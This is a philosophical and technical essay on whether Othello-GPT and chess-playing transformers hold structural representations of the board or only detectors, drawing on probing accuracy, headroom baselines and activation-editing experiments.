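The thermostat argument has a weakness. A real thermostat switches the furnace when its strip bends far enough to make or break a contact, so a strip with disordered shapes would switch it at the wrong temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski avoid this by stipulating that each shape keeps its proper effect, which in practice means rebuilding the switch to suit the new shapes. But an equally generous adjustment can keep a cut-up map usable, as with the secret agent who has memorised how the squares fit together.

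The verdict therefore depends on how far the experimenter lets the consumer adapt. If the later layers of a network stay fixed, almost any change to the codes will do damage, even if the codes are mere detectors, but if those layers can change without limit, even a genuine map might survive scrambling. Any relabelling test on board codes has to specify how much the later layers may change.

### Sensitivity to the relation itself

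Shea's work suggests a way to deal with the problem, because it covers how the consumer operates as well as how it performs. Shea requires some part of the system to be causally sensitive to the relation between the vehicles.

Processing in a rat's hippocampus is sensitive to which place cells activate each other. Suppose the cells for nearby places also happened to have similar colours, so that the colours formed a perfect map of the maze. Nothing in the rat's brain responds to the colour of a neuron, so this map couldn't help the rat find food.

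Joint firing, however, can help a rat choose a route. When the rat pauses before setting off, its place cells sometimes fire in sequences that trace possible routes. If the rat picks the route whose sequence finishes soonest, as Shea supposes for the sake of the example, its choice depends directly on how the cells are linked, and the choice is good because those links correspond to distances.

Shea also wants the sensitivity to be systematic. If one cell triggering another counts as a single step of a route, it should count as a single step for other pairs of cells too. The relation must also exist independently of how the consumer reacts. Otherwise Newman's problem returns, because someone could take a look-up table with a separate entry for each code and call two codes "neighbours" whenever the table treats them alike. This gives a reason to discount a consumer that has memorised a key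 to a scrambled map, since it looks up each piece separately and the arrangement of the pieces doesn't affect what it does.

Artiga illustrates the condition with a hypothesis about how a brain tracks which features belong to the same object. Some cells respond to yellow things and others to round things, and when the two groups fire in step, the brain treats yellow and round as features of one object. In an experiment on an awake macaque, two cells fired in step when a single bar crossed the regions they respond to, but not when two separate bars did. That result establishes a correspondence, but to exploit it the brain would also need cells that respond to the timing. Neuroscientists have proposed "coincidence detectors" that would do this. Similarly, someone who finds a board-like pattern in a network still has to look for a later component that responds to the pattern.

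A transformer is automatically a little sensitive to the angles between directions in its activation space. A neuron in a later layer responds to how far the activation vector extends along some direction. If the directions for c4 and d4 overlap, a neuron that responds to one will also respond partly to the other, so the angle between them affects later computation. But the overlap could easily be interference that the network would do better without. On Shea's view, the sensitivity must also help to explain why the system succeeds, and interference wouldn't.

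A thermostat's strip also differs from a map in that it has only one shape at a time, while a traveller uses many parts of a map on a single journey. Shea thinks structural representations need parts that work together in this way, so honeybee dances don't qualify. Different dances tell other bees to fly in different directions, and the dances relate to one another much as the directions do, but a bee that follows one dance doesn't compare it with others. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, one activation vector carries the states of all 64 squares, so a later layer could in principle use relations among them when it predicts a single move.

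### Who is in charge of the route

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think maps also differ from detectors in what controls them. They describe two people crossing a city. One has walked the route many times and reacts to familiar sights, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation. The surroundings control the first walker's choices, while the second walker's depend on what happens inside the device, which works out the route from a stored map. The device still needs a signal to determine its location, but that signal carries no information about the layout of the streets.

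A detector works like the walker who follows landmarks. Its target needn't act on it directly. For example, some bacteria contain magnetic particles that line up with magnetic north, which in their habitat reliably leads them to water without oxygen. Although the particles don't respond to oxygen itself, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski still class this as detection, because the mechanism only reacts to its surroundings in a useful way. So the long chain of computation between a list of moves and a state for f5 doesn't by itself make that state more than a detector.

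Internal control means that the vehicle changes according to rules stored in the system. It is clearest when the target is absent. People use digital maps to plan next month's trip or to consider a road they will never take, and a future or merely possible journey can't cause the map to change. Similarly, place cells fire in sequence while a rat sleeps or plans. For this to count as using a structural representation, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require the system to transform the vehicle, to use the result, for example to choose a route, and to do better the more closely the transformation resembles what would happen in the world. Internal activity that resembles nothing relevant doesn't qualify, however independent it is of the target.

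The target doesn't have to be absent, though. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also imagine a system with no senses whose internal states keep pace with its surroundings, much as a watch keeps pace with the sun. Its success would depend entirely on the resemblance between its internal process and the one outside, though an observer might take it for a detector. Such a system could never detect that it had drifted off course, so they expect real systems to combine resemblance with detection, using an internal model that predicts the detectors' output and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong.

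Othello-GPT falls somewhere between the two walkers. It receives every move, so its states depend on the record of the game at each point. But the record doesn't show which discs flip, so the network has to supply that from information stored in its weights, somewhat as the navigation device supplies the streets. It could do so by applying something like the rules of the game to an earlier position, or by combining many learned associations between sequences of moves and colours. The first would be a fairly good case of internal control, but probing the finished position doesn't show which one the network uses.

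### A checklist for board states

Defenders of structural representation agree on the core of these requirements. Williams quotes a summary by Lee and Calder, in which a system has a task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on the degree of resemblance. Gładziejewski's earlier work drew a fuller list from ordinary maps. Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* describes this list, which adds decoupling from the target and the detection of errors. Facchin, who is not a defender, has argued that structural representations and detectors are the same thing.

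For a network such as Othello-GPT, the requirements come to seven:

1. Covariation: the state changes reliably with the contents of a square. Accurate probes are evidence of this, and detectors have it too.
2. Causal use: later layers read the state, so editing it changes the predicted moves to suit the edited board. Detectors can pass this as well.
3. Relational structure: some relation among the internal codes, such as distance or angle, mirrors a relation among the squares, such as lying on the same diagonal. Researchers should be able to specify the relation in advance, or show that it holds for squares they didn't use to find it.
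4. Success that depends on that structure: the network gets worse at predicting legal moves when someone weakens the correspondence but keeps each code distinct and tied to its square. Some later component should also respond to the relation itself, and do so in a similar way across different squares.
5. An identified target: the correspondence that explains the network's success is with the board. Williams warns that a structure can match one thing only because it matches another, such as a pattern in the game records.
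6. Internal control and decoupling: the state changes by rules stored in the network, and ideally the network can also use such states for positions that lie in the future or never arise. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski don't insist on absent targets, since satellite navigation guides journeys already under way.
7. The possibility of error: the state can be wrong about the position, and the network then makes a bad prediction because of it. A system that noticed the mistake would be doing something more, closer to a traveller who stops trusting a map.

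## How strict the tests should be, and whether they exclude detectors

The checklist is useful only if some states pass it and others don't. Several philosophers think that ordinary detectors pass the tests for structural representation. If they're right, passing wouldn't distinguish a network from a thermostat. And one of the two philosophers who proposed the causal test doubts that structural representations are the only genuine ones, so a state might fail that test and still represent something.

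### Warning lights and spring scales

Morgan starts from a definition by the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, which Morgan considers the best version of the structural idea. On this definition, one system represents another if the two share a structure, causal links between them maintain that structure, and an organism uses the first to guide its behaviour towards the second. Dretske's definition of a detector already includes the causal link and the use, so only the shared structure could distinguish structural representations from detectors. Morgan thinks every detector has that too. The positions of a fuel gauge come in the same order as amounts of fuel. A car's oil light has only two states, but the difference between them corresponds to a difference in the oil, so the light measures something in the same sense as the gauge.

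The daily clocks inside animals and plants satisfy both definitions. They cycle as day and night do, daylight keeps them on time, and organisms use them to time their activities. The clock of a Somalian cavefish that evolved in darkness for millions of years satisfies neither definition. It has a period of 47 hours and doesn't track anything outside the fish.

Morgan also explains why maps and warning lights seem so different. When people think of internal maps, they picture the mental models that someone uses to remember or plan a journey. This is offline use, which Morgan regards as separate from structure. The groove in Ramsey's second car, for example, has structure but works only while the car is moving.

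If Morgan is right, a state that tracks the disc on f5 and helps later layers predict c5 is as much a representation as a map is. Accurate probes and successful edits would be enough to establish this, and a search for board-like relations among the squares would measure only how rich the representation was. But it would be the kind of representation found in a plant's circadian clock, and calling it mental would require evidence of offline use.

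The philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro reach a similar conclusion by imagining a series of spring scales. The first spring stretches one centimetre with each gram added and doesn't move in between. It can still represent weight, just as a digital watch can represent time although its display jumps. The next spring moves only once every two grams, the one after that every four, and so on, until the last moves just once, at 100 kilograms. That last spring is a switch, which makes it a detector. Nirshberg and Shapiro see no point in the series at which the resemblance to weight disappears, so they treat detectors as the crudest structural representations. On their view, a readable board state is already a structural representation, and the remaining question is how much structure it has.

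The two ends of a gradual series still differ. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, point out that many useful notions come in degrees, and that borderline cases don't disqualify the clear ones. The series also varies only how many lengths the spring can have, not how the scale uses them. A device could treat a thousand lengths as a thousand unrelated signals. An Othello square can only be black, white or empty, so the code for a single square is close to the crude end of the series in any network. A richer structure would have to hold among the codes for different squares.

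The critics agree that a set of detectors isn't automatically a structural representation. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), describes a hygrometer in one room and a thermometer in another. Each shares a structure with what it measures, but the pair needn't share a structure with anything. Nirshberg and Shapiro concede the same about vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. A relation among the calls might match how high up the predators usually are, but the monkeys respond to each call separately, so the set of calls is not a structural representation. Morgan's argument about single detectors may well be correct, but it gives no reason to expect sixty-four detectors together to share the geometry of a board. Tests of the relations among squares can distinguish networks that work differently,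 whatever we call their internal states.

Nirshberg and Shapiro also reply to the example of the thermostat with disordered shapes. They imagine a sheet of brain cells in which four active cells form a square. The same cells laid out in a single row could still depict a square, provided that later processing treated the cells that were neighbours in the sheet as neighbours. Measuring distances between activation vectors could therefore mislead, since later layers might treat two board squares as neighbours even though their codes are far apart. But if only that treatment makes two codes neighbours, Newman's problem returns.

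### States in the right order

Facchin's main target is a stricter account, which Gładziejewski (2015) modelled on ordinary maps in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*. It sets four conditions: the state must share a structure with its target, the system must use that structure to guide its actions towards the target, the state must be able to function without contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect when the state is wrong. Facchin argues that some detectors meet all four.

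Facchin's most original argument is that detectors use structure too. Facchin accepts that a thermostat could work with its strip's shapes in the wrong order, as long as each shape still went with the right temperature. But the room's temperature changes, and the strip has to go through the corresponding shapes in the same sequence and at the same times. If the room goes from 17 °C to 20 °C to 23 °C and the strip skips to its shape for 23 °C too early, the furnace does the wrong thing. So the thermostat depends on a match between two sequences, and a sequence is a structure. The vervets depend on such a match too, because they need their calls to come in the same order as the predators.

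By this standard, every accurate probe of Othello-GPT has already found an exploited structure. In the example game, the disc on e5 changes colour four times, and a network that tracks the disc has to go through the same sequence of changes at the same points in the game.

However, nobody could disturb this sequence without also making the state for e5 wrong at some point. The sequence is covariation, the first item on the checklist, described over a whole game. Facchin's discussion of litmus paper shows this. Someone dips the paper in a liquid, takes it out and then dilutes the liquid, so the paper's colour no longer matches the liquid. Facchin replies that the paper is now indicating wrongly, and that the match in time breaks down for exactly as long as the indication is wrong.

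Facchin would accept this description but draw the opposite conclusion, that detection is a case of structural similarity. But an experimenter can try to rearrange the relations among the codes for different squares while each code still goes with its own square, and then see whether the network gets worse. There is no comparable test for the order of the thermostat's states in time. The thermostat also has no part that compares the strip's present shape with an earlier one, so it fails Shea's requirement that some component respond to the relation itself. Facchin rightly says that it would be arbitrary to exclude structures in time as such, but these requirements don't do that. A network with a component that responded to the order of its own states could still pass.

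### Robots that push cubes

Facchin's examples for the condition about working out of contact with the target are simple robots from the 1990s. DidaBots, which had only four sensors, all on their sides, gathered scattered cubes into heaps. A robot that ran into a cube head-on couldn't sense it and pushed it along. When a side sensor picked up another cube, the robot turned away and left the first cube next to the second. The robot therefore pushed a cube only while none of its sensors was in contact with one. Another robot had to follow a moving target. When no target was in view, a touch receptor that fed its own noisy output back into itself made the robot spin until it found one.

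Both robots technically satisfy the condition, but neither has anything inside it that tracks the absent target. The DidaBot's sensors correctly register that there is no cube beside them. The noise that starts the second robot spinning doesn't resemble the target's position, and a slightly closer resemblance wouldn't improve the robot's performance. For internal control, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require a resemblance that improves performance as it gets closer. Lack of contact is therefore too weak a condition by itself, and a board state shouldn't get credit merely for being active when its square is missing from the list of moves.

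A robot built by Simon Bovet is a more serious case, because Facchin argues that it meets all four conditions together. It has a small network for each sense and one for its motors. Each network compares its current state with the state predicted from the other networks' activity, such as a widening view when the robot moves forward, and passes on the difference. The motors run only when there is a difference. In a T-shaped maze, the robot learned to find a reward in one of the arms by turning towards the side on which it had felt a cue. It had no contact with the reward when it set off. A built-in mismatch in its battery reading started it moving.

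But it is no longer obvious that this robot contains only detectors. It has learned how its senses change together and uses this to predict one sense from another. Facchin acknowledges that the robot behaves as if it were comparing its input with the output of an internal model. Somebody could reply that enough detectors, connected in the right way, form a model, and that the robot passes the tests because it has one.

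### The alarm with a capacitor

To block that reply, Facchin describes a device that meets the conditions but that he thinks nobody would say contains a representation. The device is a smoke alarm on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce heavy, poisonous fumes. The fumes stay near the floor after the fire is out, so the alarm can't sense them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm is ringing and then releases it slowly. A longer fire produces more fumes and leaves more charge in the capacitor, so with the right capacitor, the alarm keeps ringing after the fire is out and stops when the ventilation has cleared the fumes.

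The capacitor's charge rises and falls with the fumes, although the two never interact. If the capacitor runs down too quickly or too slowly, the alarm stops at the wrong time. The engineer then adds a timer and a heat sensor. If the smoke sensor goes off but the room doesn't get hotter within a set time, the timer cuts the power, so the system can also correct a false alarm. Facchin concludes that the capacitor meets all four conditions while acting only as a battery.

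This example is harder to dismiss than the thermostat. A large charge takes longer to run out because it has to pass through all the smaller charges first, and a large quantity of fumes takes longer to clear for a similar reason. So the order of the capacitor's states helps to explain why the alarm stops when it should. The charge seems to stand in for the fumes, as the groove in Ramsey's car does for the track, and anyone who accepts the groove as a representation has little reason to reject the capacitor. If so, structural representations can occur in very simple devices, which is awkward for people who hoped the notion would pick out something special about minds.

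Facchin's better point is that adding the timer and the heat sensor doesn't change how the capacitor works. If the charge wasn't a representation before, it is hard to see how a circuit elsewhere in the device could make it one. The ability to detect errors seems to belong to the system as a whole, and it would be odd to deny that a board state represents anything just because no other part of the network checks it.

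Facchin uses two cases to argue that the link between accuracy and success can't settle whether something is a representation. A gun is unreliable if its firing pin's position doesn't match the trigger's, so accuracy matters to success even though the pin isn't a representation. Research on optimism also suggests that people sometimes do better because their beliefs about the future are too rosy. Those beliefs are surely representations, but their accuracy isn't what makes them useful.

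If Facchin is right, a decoded board state could meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions and we might still have no reason to call it a representation. That wouldn't show that it isn't one. Facchin leaves open whether Ramsey's other accepted notion, input-output representation, meets the challenge, so the board state might still qualify as a representation of that kind.

### Five things "structural representation" can mean

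Artiga suspects that the critics and defenders are mostly talking past each other because they have different definitions in mind. Each definition in the table adds one requirement to the definition above it.

| What the definition adds | An example that meets it |
|---|---|
| A structural correspondence helps explain why the states are useful | A cricket's on–off cell for bat sounds |
| The system relies on relations among the states | A bee that links a colour with nectar |
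| Some component responds to those relations | Brain cells that detect when others fire together |
| The system performs varied operations on the states | An insect that compares a remembered view with the present one |
| The system can use the states offline | A rat that plans a route with its place cells |

Artiga agrees that detectors are structural representations on the weakest definition. The next definition excludes the cricket's cell but still includes very simple learning. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, and bees nearby learn to link pink with nectar. Bees near a field of sunflowers learn to link yellow with nectar. When the paint comes off, the first group can no longer find food reliably. The sunflower bees do better because the link between their two internal states matches a lasting link between colour and nectar, but this may require only two connected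 detectors.

Othello-GPT could easily resemble the bees. Its later layers might contain thousands of learned links from particular combinations of discs to particular moves. Those links would match the rules of the game, and weakening them would make the network perform worse. Its success would then depend on a relation, but one that has little to do with whether the codes for neighbouring squares are arranged in any board-like way. This is one reason for the checklist to include a test of relations among the codes themselves.

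The stricter definitions exclude simple detectors, but one of Artiga's two doubts about them is that the added features, rather than the structural correspondence, may be what justifies calling something a representation. Being able to think about something absent is already a good reason to say that an animal represents it. And if even a cricket's cell depends on a structural correspondence, the correspondence may not be what makes the rat's map such a clear case of representation.

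This is a good question, but it depends on treating the correspondence in the cell and the one in the map as the same feature. In Shea's example of the rat choosing a route, offline planning works *because* of a correspondence among many states. Artiga grants that offline use probably needs some such correspondence, so it is difficult to credit either offline use or correspondence alone.

Artiga also doubts that the features naturally occur together. A circadian clock can keep time for some days without light, so a detector can work offline. The brain supposedly links colour with shape through joint firing, which involves a component that responds to a relation but performs only one simple operation. A definition that requires every feature in the table might therefore describe separate abilities that happen to occur together in rats. This seems correct as far as the examples go.

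If Artiga is right, a board state could be a structural representation in one sense but not in another, so anyone reporting a result would have to say which sense they meant. Even if the state qualified in that sense, it wouldn't follow that its structure made it a clear case of representation.

### Do detectors need to be excluded?

Lee and Calder defend structural representation and suggest several ways to answer Facchin. Defenders could look for a fifth condition, but Lee and Calder admit that nobody has a good candidate. Defenders could also describe the existing conditions more finely, since the correspondence a rat uses to compare possible routes is plainly stronger than the one in a thermostat. Or they could say that structural representations differ from detectors only in degree, depending on such things as how many relations the system can use and how far its states depend on outside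 stimulation. The finer description is the most attractive answer, but Lee and Calder leave most of it for later work. The checklist's requirement of relations among different squares is one attempt at a finer description for board games.

They also consider accepting Facchin's examples as representations. This wouldn't make everything a representation, because the robots are much more elaborate than a single neuron that fires in response to a stimulus. But if every detector exploits some structure, as Facchin claims, then requiring structure would exclude nothing, even though that requirement was supposed to be central to the account. Only offline use and error detection would separate the robots from the neuron.

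Lee and Calder treat the four conditions as enough for representation, but they allow that there may be other ways to represent. A board state that failed any of the conditions, perhaps because the network never checks it for mistakes, would not be a structural representation in their sense, but it might still represent something.

Miłkowski (2017) goes further in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda* ("Madness rather than method"), which discusses a book by Gładziejewski, his co-author on the causal test. Miłkowski argues that Ramsey's classification misled Gładziejewski into claiming that only structural representations are genuine. He also thinks that one of the conditions is too strong and excludes biologically plausible cases. Facchin cites him as someone who would drop the requirement that a state can work out of contact with its target. Gładziejewski (2017) defends the distinction between online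 and offline use in his reply, *Mechaniczne reprezentacje strukturalne i niemechanistyczna psychologia potoczna?*. He maintains that, among representations that belong to parts of a mind rather than the whole person, only structural ones *unambiguously* meet Ramsey's challenge.

The word "unambiguously" narrows the disagreement, since it leaves room for less clear cases. If Miłkowski is right, passing the causal test can show what kind of representation a board state is, but failing it leaves open whether the state is a representation of some other kind. A pluralist still has to say what a detector must do to count as a representation, or the firing pin will count too. Rupert answers that the state must belong to a system with distinctively cognitive forms of processing. Facchin objects that Rupert never explains what those forms are, and without an explanation we can't use Rupert's answer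 to decide whether a network that predicts Othello moves is such a system.

### Why the results should stay separate

Researchers who study a decoded board state should report the result of each test on the checklist and the choices that affect how to interpret it, such as which relation they looked for and how far they let the later layers adapt. If a result comes in degrees, they should give the number.

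Lee and Calder separate conceptual objections, which concern whether the conditions are enough to make something a representation, from empirical ones, which concern whether our best theories need such representations. A single yes or no to the question "does Othello-GPT represent the board?" fails to distinguish the two. Suppose experiments showed that the network has a separate state for each square, that its later layers use every one of them, and that no relation among them matters. Ramsey, Morgan and Miłkowski could all accept these results and still interpret them differently. Ramsey would say that the network has no map of the board, Morgan would give its states the same standing as a map, and Miłkowski could allow that they represent the board in some other way.

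Now suppose that in a second network the relations among the states matter a great deal. Ramsey would change his answer, but Morgan would already have counted the states as structural representations, and Facchin would still ask why they are more than causal relays. A reader couldn't tell from Morgan's and Facchin's answers alone that the second network works differently from the first.

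## Decoding the board state and editing it

Li and colleagues checked Othello-GPT's most probable next move at every step of games outside its training data. Only 0.01% of these moves were illegal, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test whether the network had simply memorised games, they picked one of Black's four possible first moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

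So the network has learned something more general than a list of games. The first two tests on the checklist, covariation and causal use, check whether this includes a record of the board that the network uses.

### Which labels make the board readable

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe, applied after the third layer, got 20.4% of squares wrong, against 27.6% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The untrained network is the right comparison because even random weights pass on some information about which squares players have used. Training seemed to have made the board only slightly easier to decode.

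Probes with an extra layer of computation did far better. After the network's seventh layer, they got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. On the network trained on human games, their lowest error rate was 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a non-linear way.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the obvious caution that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. Comparison with the untrained network partly addresses this. Its activations also contain traces of the moves, so a probe that could work out the board from the moves alone should have done well there too. But the trained network might have done most of the computation and the probe only the last step, which turned out to be roughly what happened.

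Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of black and white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99% accuracy by the fourth layer and 99.6% at its best. Linear probes for black and white had never got above 80%.

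A little algebra explains the difference. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. If $r$ is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs", then

$$r = ct, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad c = rt.$$

Suppose the network stores $r$ along one direction and $t$ along another. A probe has to multiply the two to recover the colour, but a linear probe can only add. If it reads $r$ alone, it gets every disc right on Black's turns and every disc wrong on White's. A non-linear probe can multiply them. So Li and colleagues' probe did compute something, but only a conversion from the network's labels into their own.

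Under the mine/theirs coding, a disc's label changes every turn unless the disc is flipped, as long as nobody passes. In the example position, White is to play and the disc on f5 is white, so its label is "mine". After White plays c5, the disc on f5 is still white, but it is Black's turn, so the label becomes "theirs". The same move flips the disc on e5 from black to white, so its label is "theirs" both before and after.

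Nanda took the result as evidence that networks generally store features as directions. He thought it only slightly strengthened the case that learning to predict the next token can produce a model of the world.

### What a board without flips would score

An accuracy of 99.6% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Guessing each square's most common contents at that point in the game, without using the activations, would score 61.8%. The accuracy of about 35% that Nanda and colleagues reported for an untrained network is too low to be a useful baseline.

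Someone who read the list of moves and ignored every flip would do better still. In the example position, they would get 62 of the 64 squares right, or 97%, and would be wrong only in thinking that e5 is white and f5 is black. But those two errors would make them miss two of White's legal moves, d3 and d7, and wrongly allow e2, e7 and g5. Because most squares are easy, a high average can hide mistakes on the squares that determine which moves are legal.

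Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to correct for this. The floor is the accuracy that a decoder can reach from some simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

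The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained decoders on summaries of the moves that included who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but left out all flips. These decoders were about 80% accurate overall, but only about 64% accurate on occupied squares. Garg then trained probes on the original Othello-GPT, using 1,000 random games.

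| Labels and probe | Probe accuracy | Floor without flips | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black/white, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs, linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe scores (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. It does worse than someone who never flips a disc, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The size of the negative score means little, because Garg's best floor comes from a more powerful decoder than the probe. When both decoders are linear, the floor falls to 0.762 and the score is −0.07, which supports the same conclusion.

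The mine/theirs probe recovers (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or a little over 0.92, of the gap between 0.81 and perfect accuracy. Garg also tested a linear decoder on the no-flip summary with and without the activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for mine/theirs labels but did not raise it for black/white labels. The activations therefore contain information about the effects of flips, which a linear probe can read if it uses mine/theirs labels.

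The middle row probably understates the non-linear probe's performance, because Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than Li and colleagues used. If Li and colleagues' accuracy of 98.3% held on Garg's test positions, the share of the headroom would be about 0.9.

The score also depends on the choice of floor. Garg points out that a summary that included rough guesses about flips would raise the floor. For example, it could include the guess that a disc placed long ago in the middle of the board has probably changed colour. And a high share doesn't show how the network gets the flips right.

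Chess boards can be decoded about as accurately. Karvonen trained linear probes with 13 labels, one for each type of piece on each side and one for an empty square. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the sixteen-layer network and 99.1% in the eight-layer one, compared with about 75% in untrained copies. Karvonen used separate probes for White's and Black's turns, which avoids the multiplication problem. A baseline like Garg's would also be useful here, because the notation usually gives the piece and its destination, and most pieces don't move on any given turn.

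Accuracy peaked at the sixth layer of the smaller chess network but didn't reach a similar level until the twelfth layer of the larger one, which eventually computed a slightly more accurate board. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board state as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

### How an edit works

A probe could recover all the headroom from information that the network never uses, so the second test needs edits. Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of edit as Karvonen, $x' = x + \alpha p_d$, at each layer. Suppose $p_d$ is the direction for "theirs" on f5. To see what the push does, take the dot product of both sides with some other vector $w$:

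$$w \cdot x' = w \cdot x + \alpha\,(w \cdot p_d).$$

If $w$ is $p_d$, the last term is $\alpha$ times the squared length of $p_d$, so a positive $\alpha$ always raises the probe's own score for "theirs", whatever the network does with the information. If $w$ is the probe direction for a different square, the edit also changes the score for that square, unless the two directions are perpendicular. If $w$ holds the input weights of a neuron in a later layer, the edit changes that neuron's input only if the weights are not perpendicular to $p_d$. So when an edit changes the predicted moves, some later part of the network must depend on the activation's component along $p_d$.

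Li and colleagues' non-linear probe doesn't have one fixed direction for each label, so they used gradient descent:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

In this formula, $B'$ is the target board and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output $p_\theta(x)$ is from it. Each step moves $x$ in the direction that reduces $\mathcal{L}$ fastest. Researchers normally use this method to adjust a network's weights, but here they keep the weights fixed and change the activations.

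Li and colleagues, who ran the non-linear edits, and Nanda and colleagues, who ran the linear ones, scored their edits in the same way. Suppose they switch f5 to black in the example position. The edited board allows three moves, d2, d6 and f2, so they compare these with the network's three most probable moves. Each illegal move among the network's three counts as an error, and so does each legal move missing from them. The table gives the average number of errors per board.

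| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, colour changed, board reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Non-linear, colour changed, board unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear, colour changed | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Linear, disc erased | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Linear, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

These are very good results. The two lists of moves have the same length, so each wrong move counts twice. An error of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong move in every seventeen boards. Adding a single vector at each layer worked as well as gradient descent, which suggests that the mine/theirs directions are close to those that later layers use. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes similar edits with a factored probe, which gives each square its own vector.

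But an edit can succeed without the exact direction. In *MetaOthello* (2026), transformers learned several variants of Othello at once. Editing the board in another variant with probe directions from ordinary Othello worked almost as well as using that variant's own directions, even where the two sets were only moderately similar. This can happen because, by the equation above, a push has some effect on a later neuron whenever the two vectors overlap, and a larger $\alpha$ can make up for a smaller overlap.

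### What the edits reveal about use

The unreachable boards are positions that no legal game can produce, so the network can't have been trained on them. Li and colleagues regarded them as an especially demanding test. The later layers don't do badly on these boards, although they should if they worked by matching whole positions against familiar ones.

The result is less surprising if the later layers process short lines of squares. Whether White can play c5 depends on the row, column and diagonals through c5. A board can be impossible as a whole even though every line on it is ordinary. A network with a separate state for each square, and many learned rules about which lines of discs permit which moves, would therefore handle an impossible board about as well as a normal one. The test is evidence against the network having memorised positions, but not against its square states being detectors.

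Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter to a particular prediction. They took the network's most probable move, edited each square in turn, and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For c5 in the example position, these would be d5, e5 and f5. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it was predicting good moves. This is stronger evidence of use than an average error rate because it connects individual squares to individual moves in the way the rules do.

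Editing a single layer is not always enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at the fifth layer and the next layer changed it back. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the change held. Nanda and colleagues likewise had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote to the stream before the edit, or that the network may repair damage to its own computations. On either explanation, the edited state is one of several places from which the network can recover the contents of a square.

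The network sometimes has the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which each happened, and from about the thirtieth move onward, the moves often came first. This still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that needs little more than a list of empty squares. Edits in the second half of the game still worked, with 0.11 errors on average. The network therefore seems to use the board state throughout the game, but not to depend on it alone later in the game.

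### Erasing chess pieces

Karvonen edited the chess networks' board state by removing a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. To do this, he subtracted the probe direction for that piece on that square. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% in the sixteen-layer network and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the eight-layer network.

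The starting figure is low mainly because the unedited network keeps outputting moves by the missing piece. Much of the improvement could therefore come simply from weakening the state for "pawn on c2", which makes moves by that pawn less likely. But the edit also leads the network to make moves that were illegal before the piece was removed. Of the edited network's moves, 92.0% were legal on the board without the piece, but only 85.4% were legal on the original board. At least 6.6% were therefore moves that the removal made possible, such as a queen moving to the square where the pawn had stood. So parts of the network that deal with other pieces also use the state of c2.

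In Karvonen's example, the edit removed the c2 pawn from the probe's reading as intended, but it also made the other pawns less distinct. The dot-product equation predicts this if the directions for pawns on different squares overlap. The overlap might reflect some useful relation among the squares, or it might just be interference.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, studied such edits in a twelve-layer chess network that they had trained on a month of online games. They scaled each edit to the size of the vector it changed:

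$$x' = x + \gamma u, \qquad \gamma = \eta\,\frac{\lVert \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert}.$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the edit, and LayerNorm is a standard step that rescales the activations before they enter a layer. With $\eta = 0.5$, the edit is half as long as the rescaled vector. Much smaller values had little or no effect, and values above about 5 made the network produce nonsense. An edit can therefore fail because it is too weak or so strong that it disrupts other computations, and neither failure would show that the network does not use the board state.

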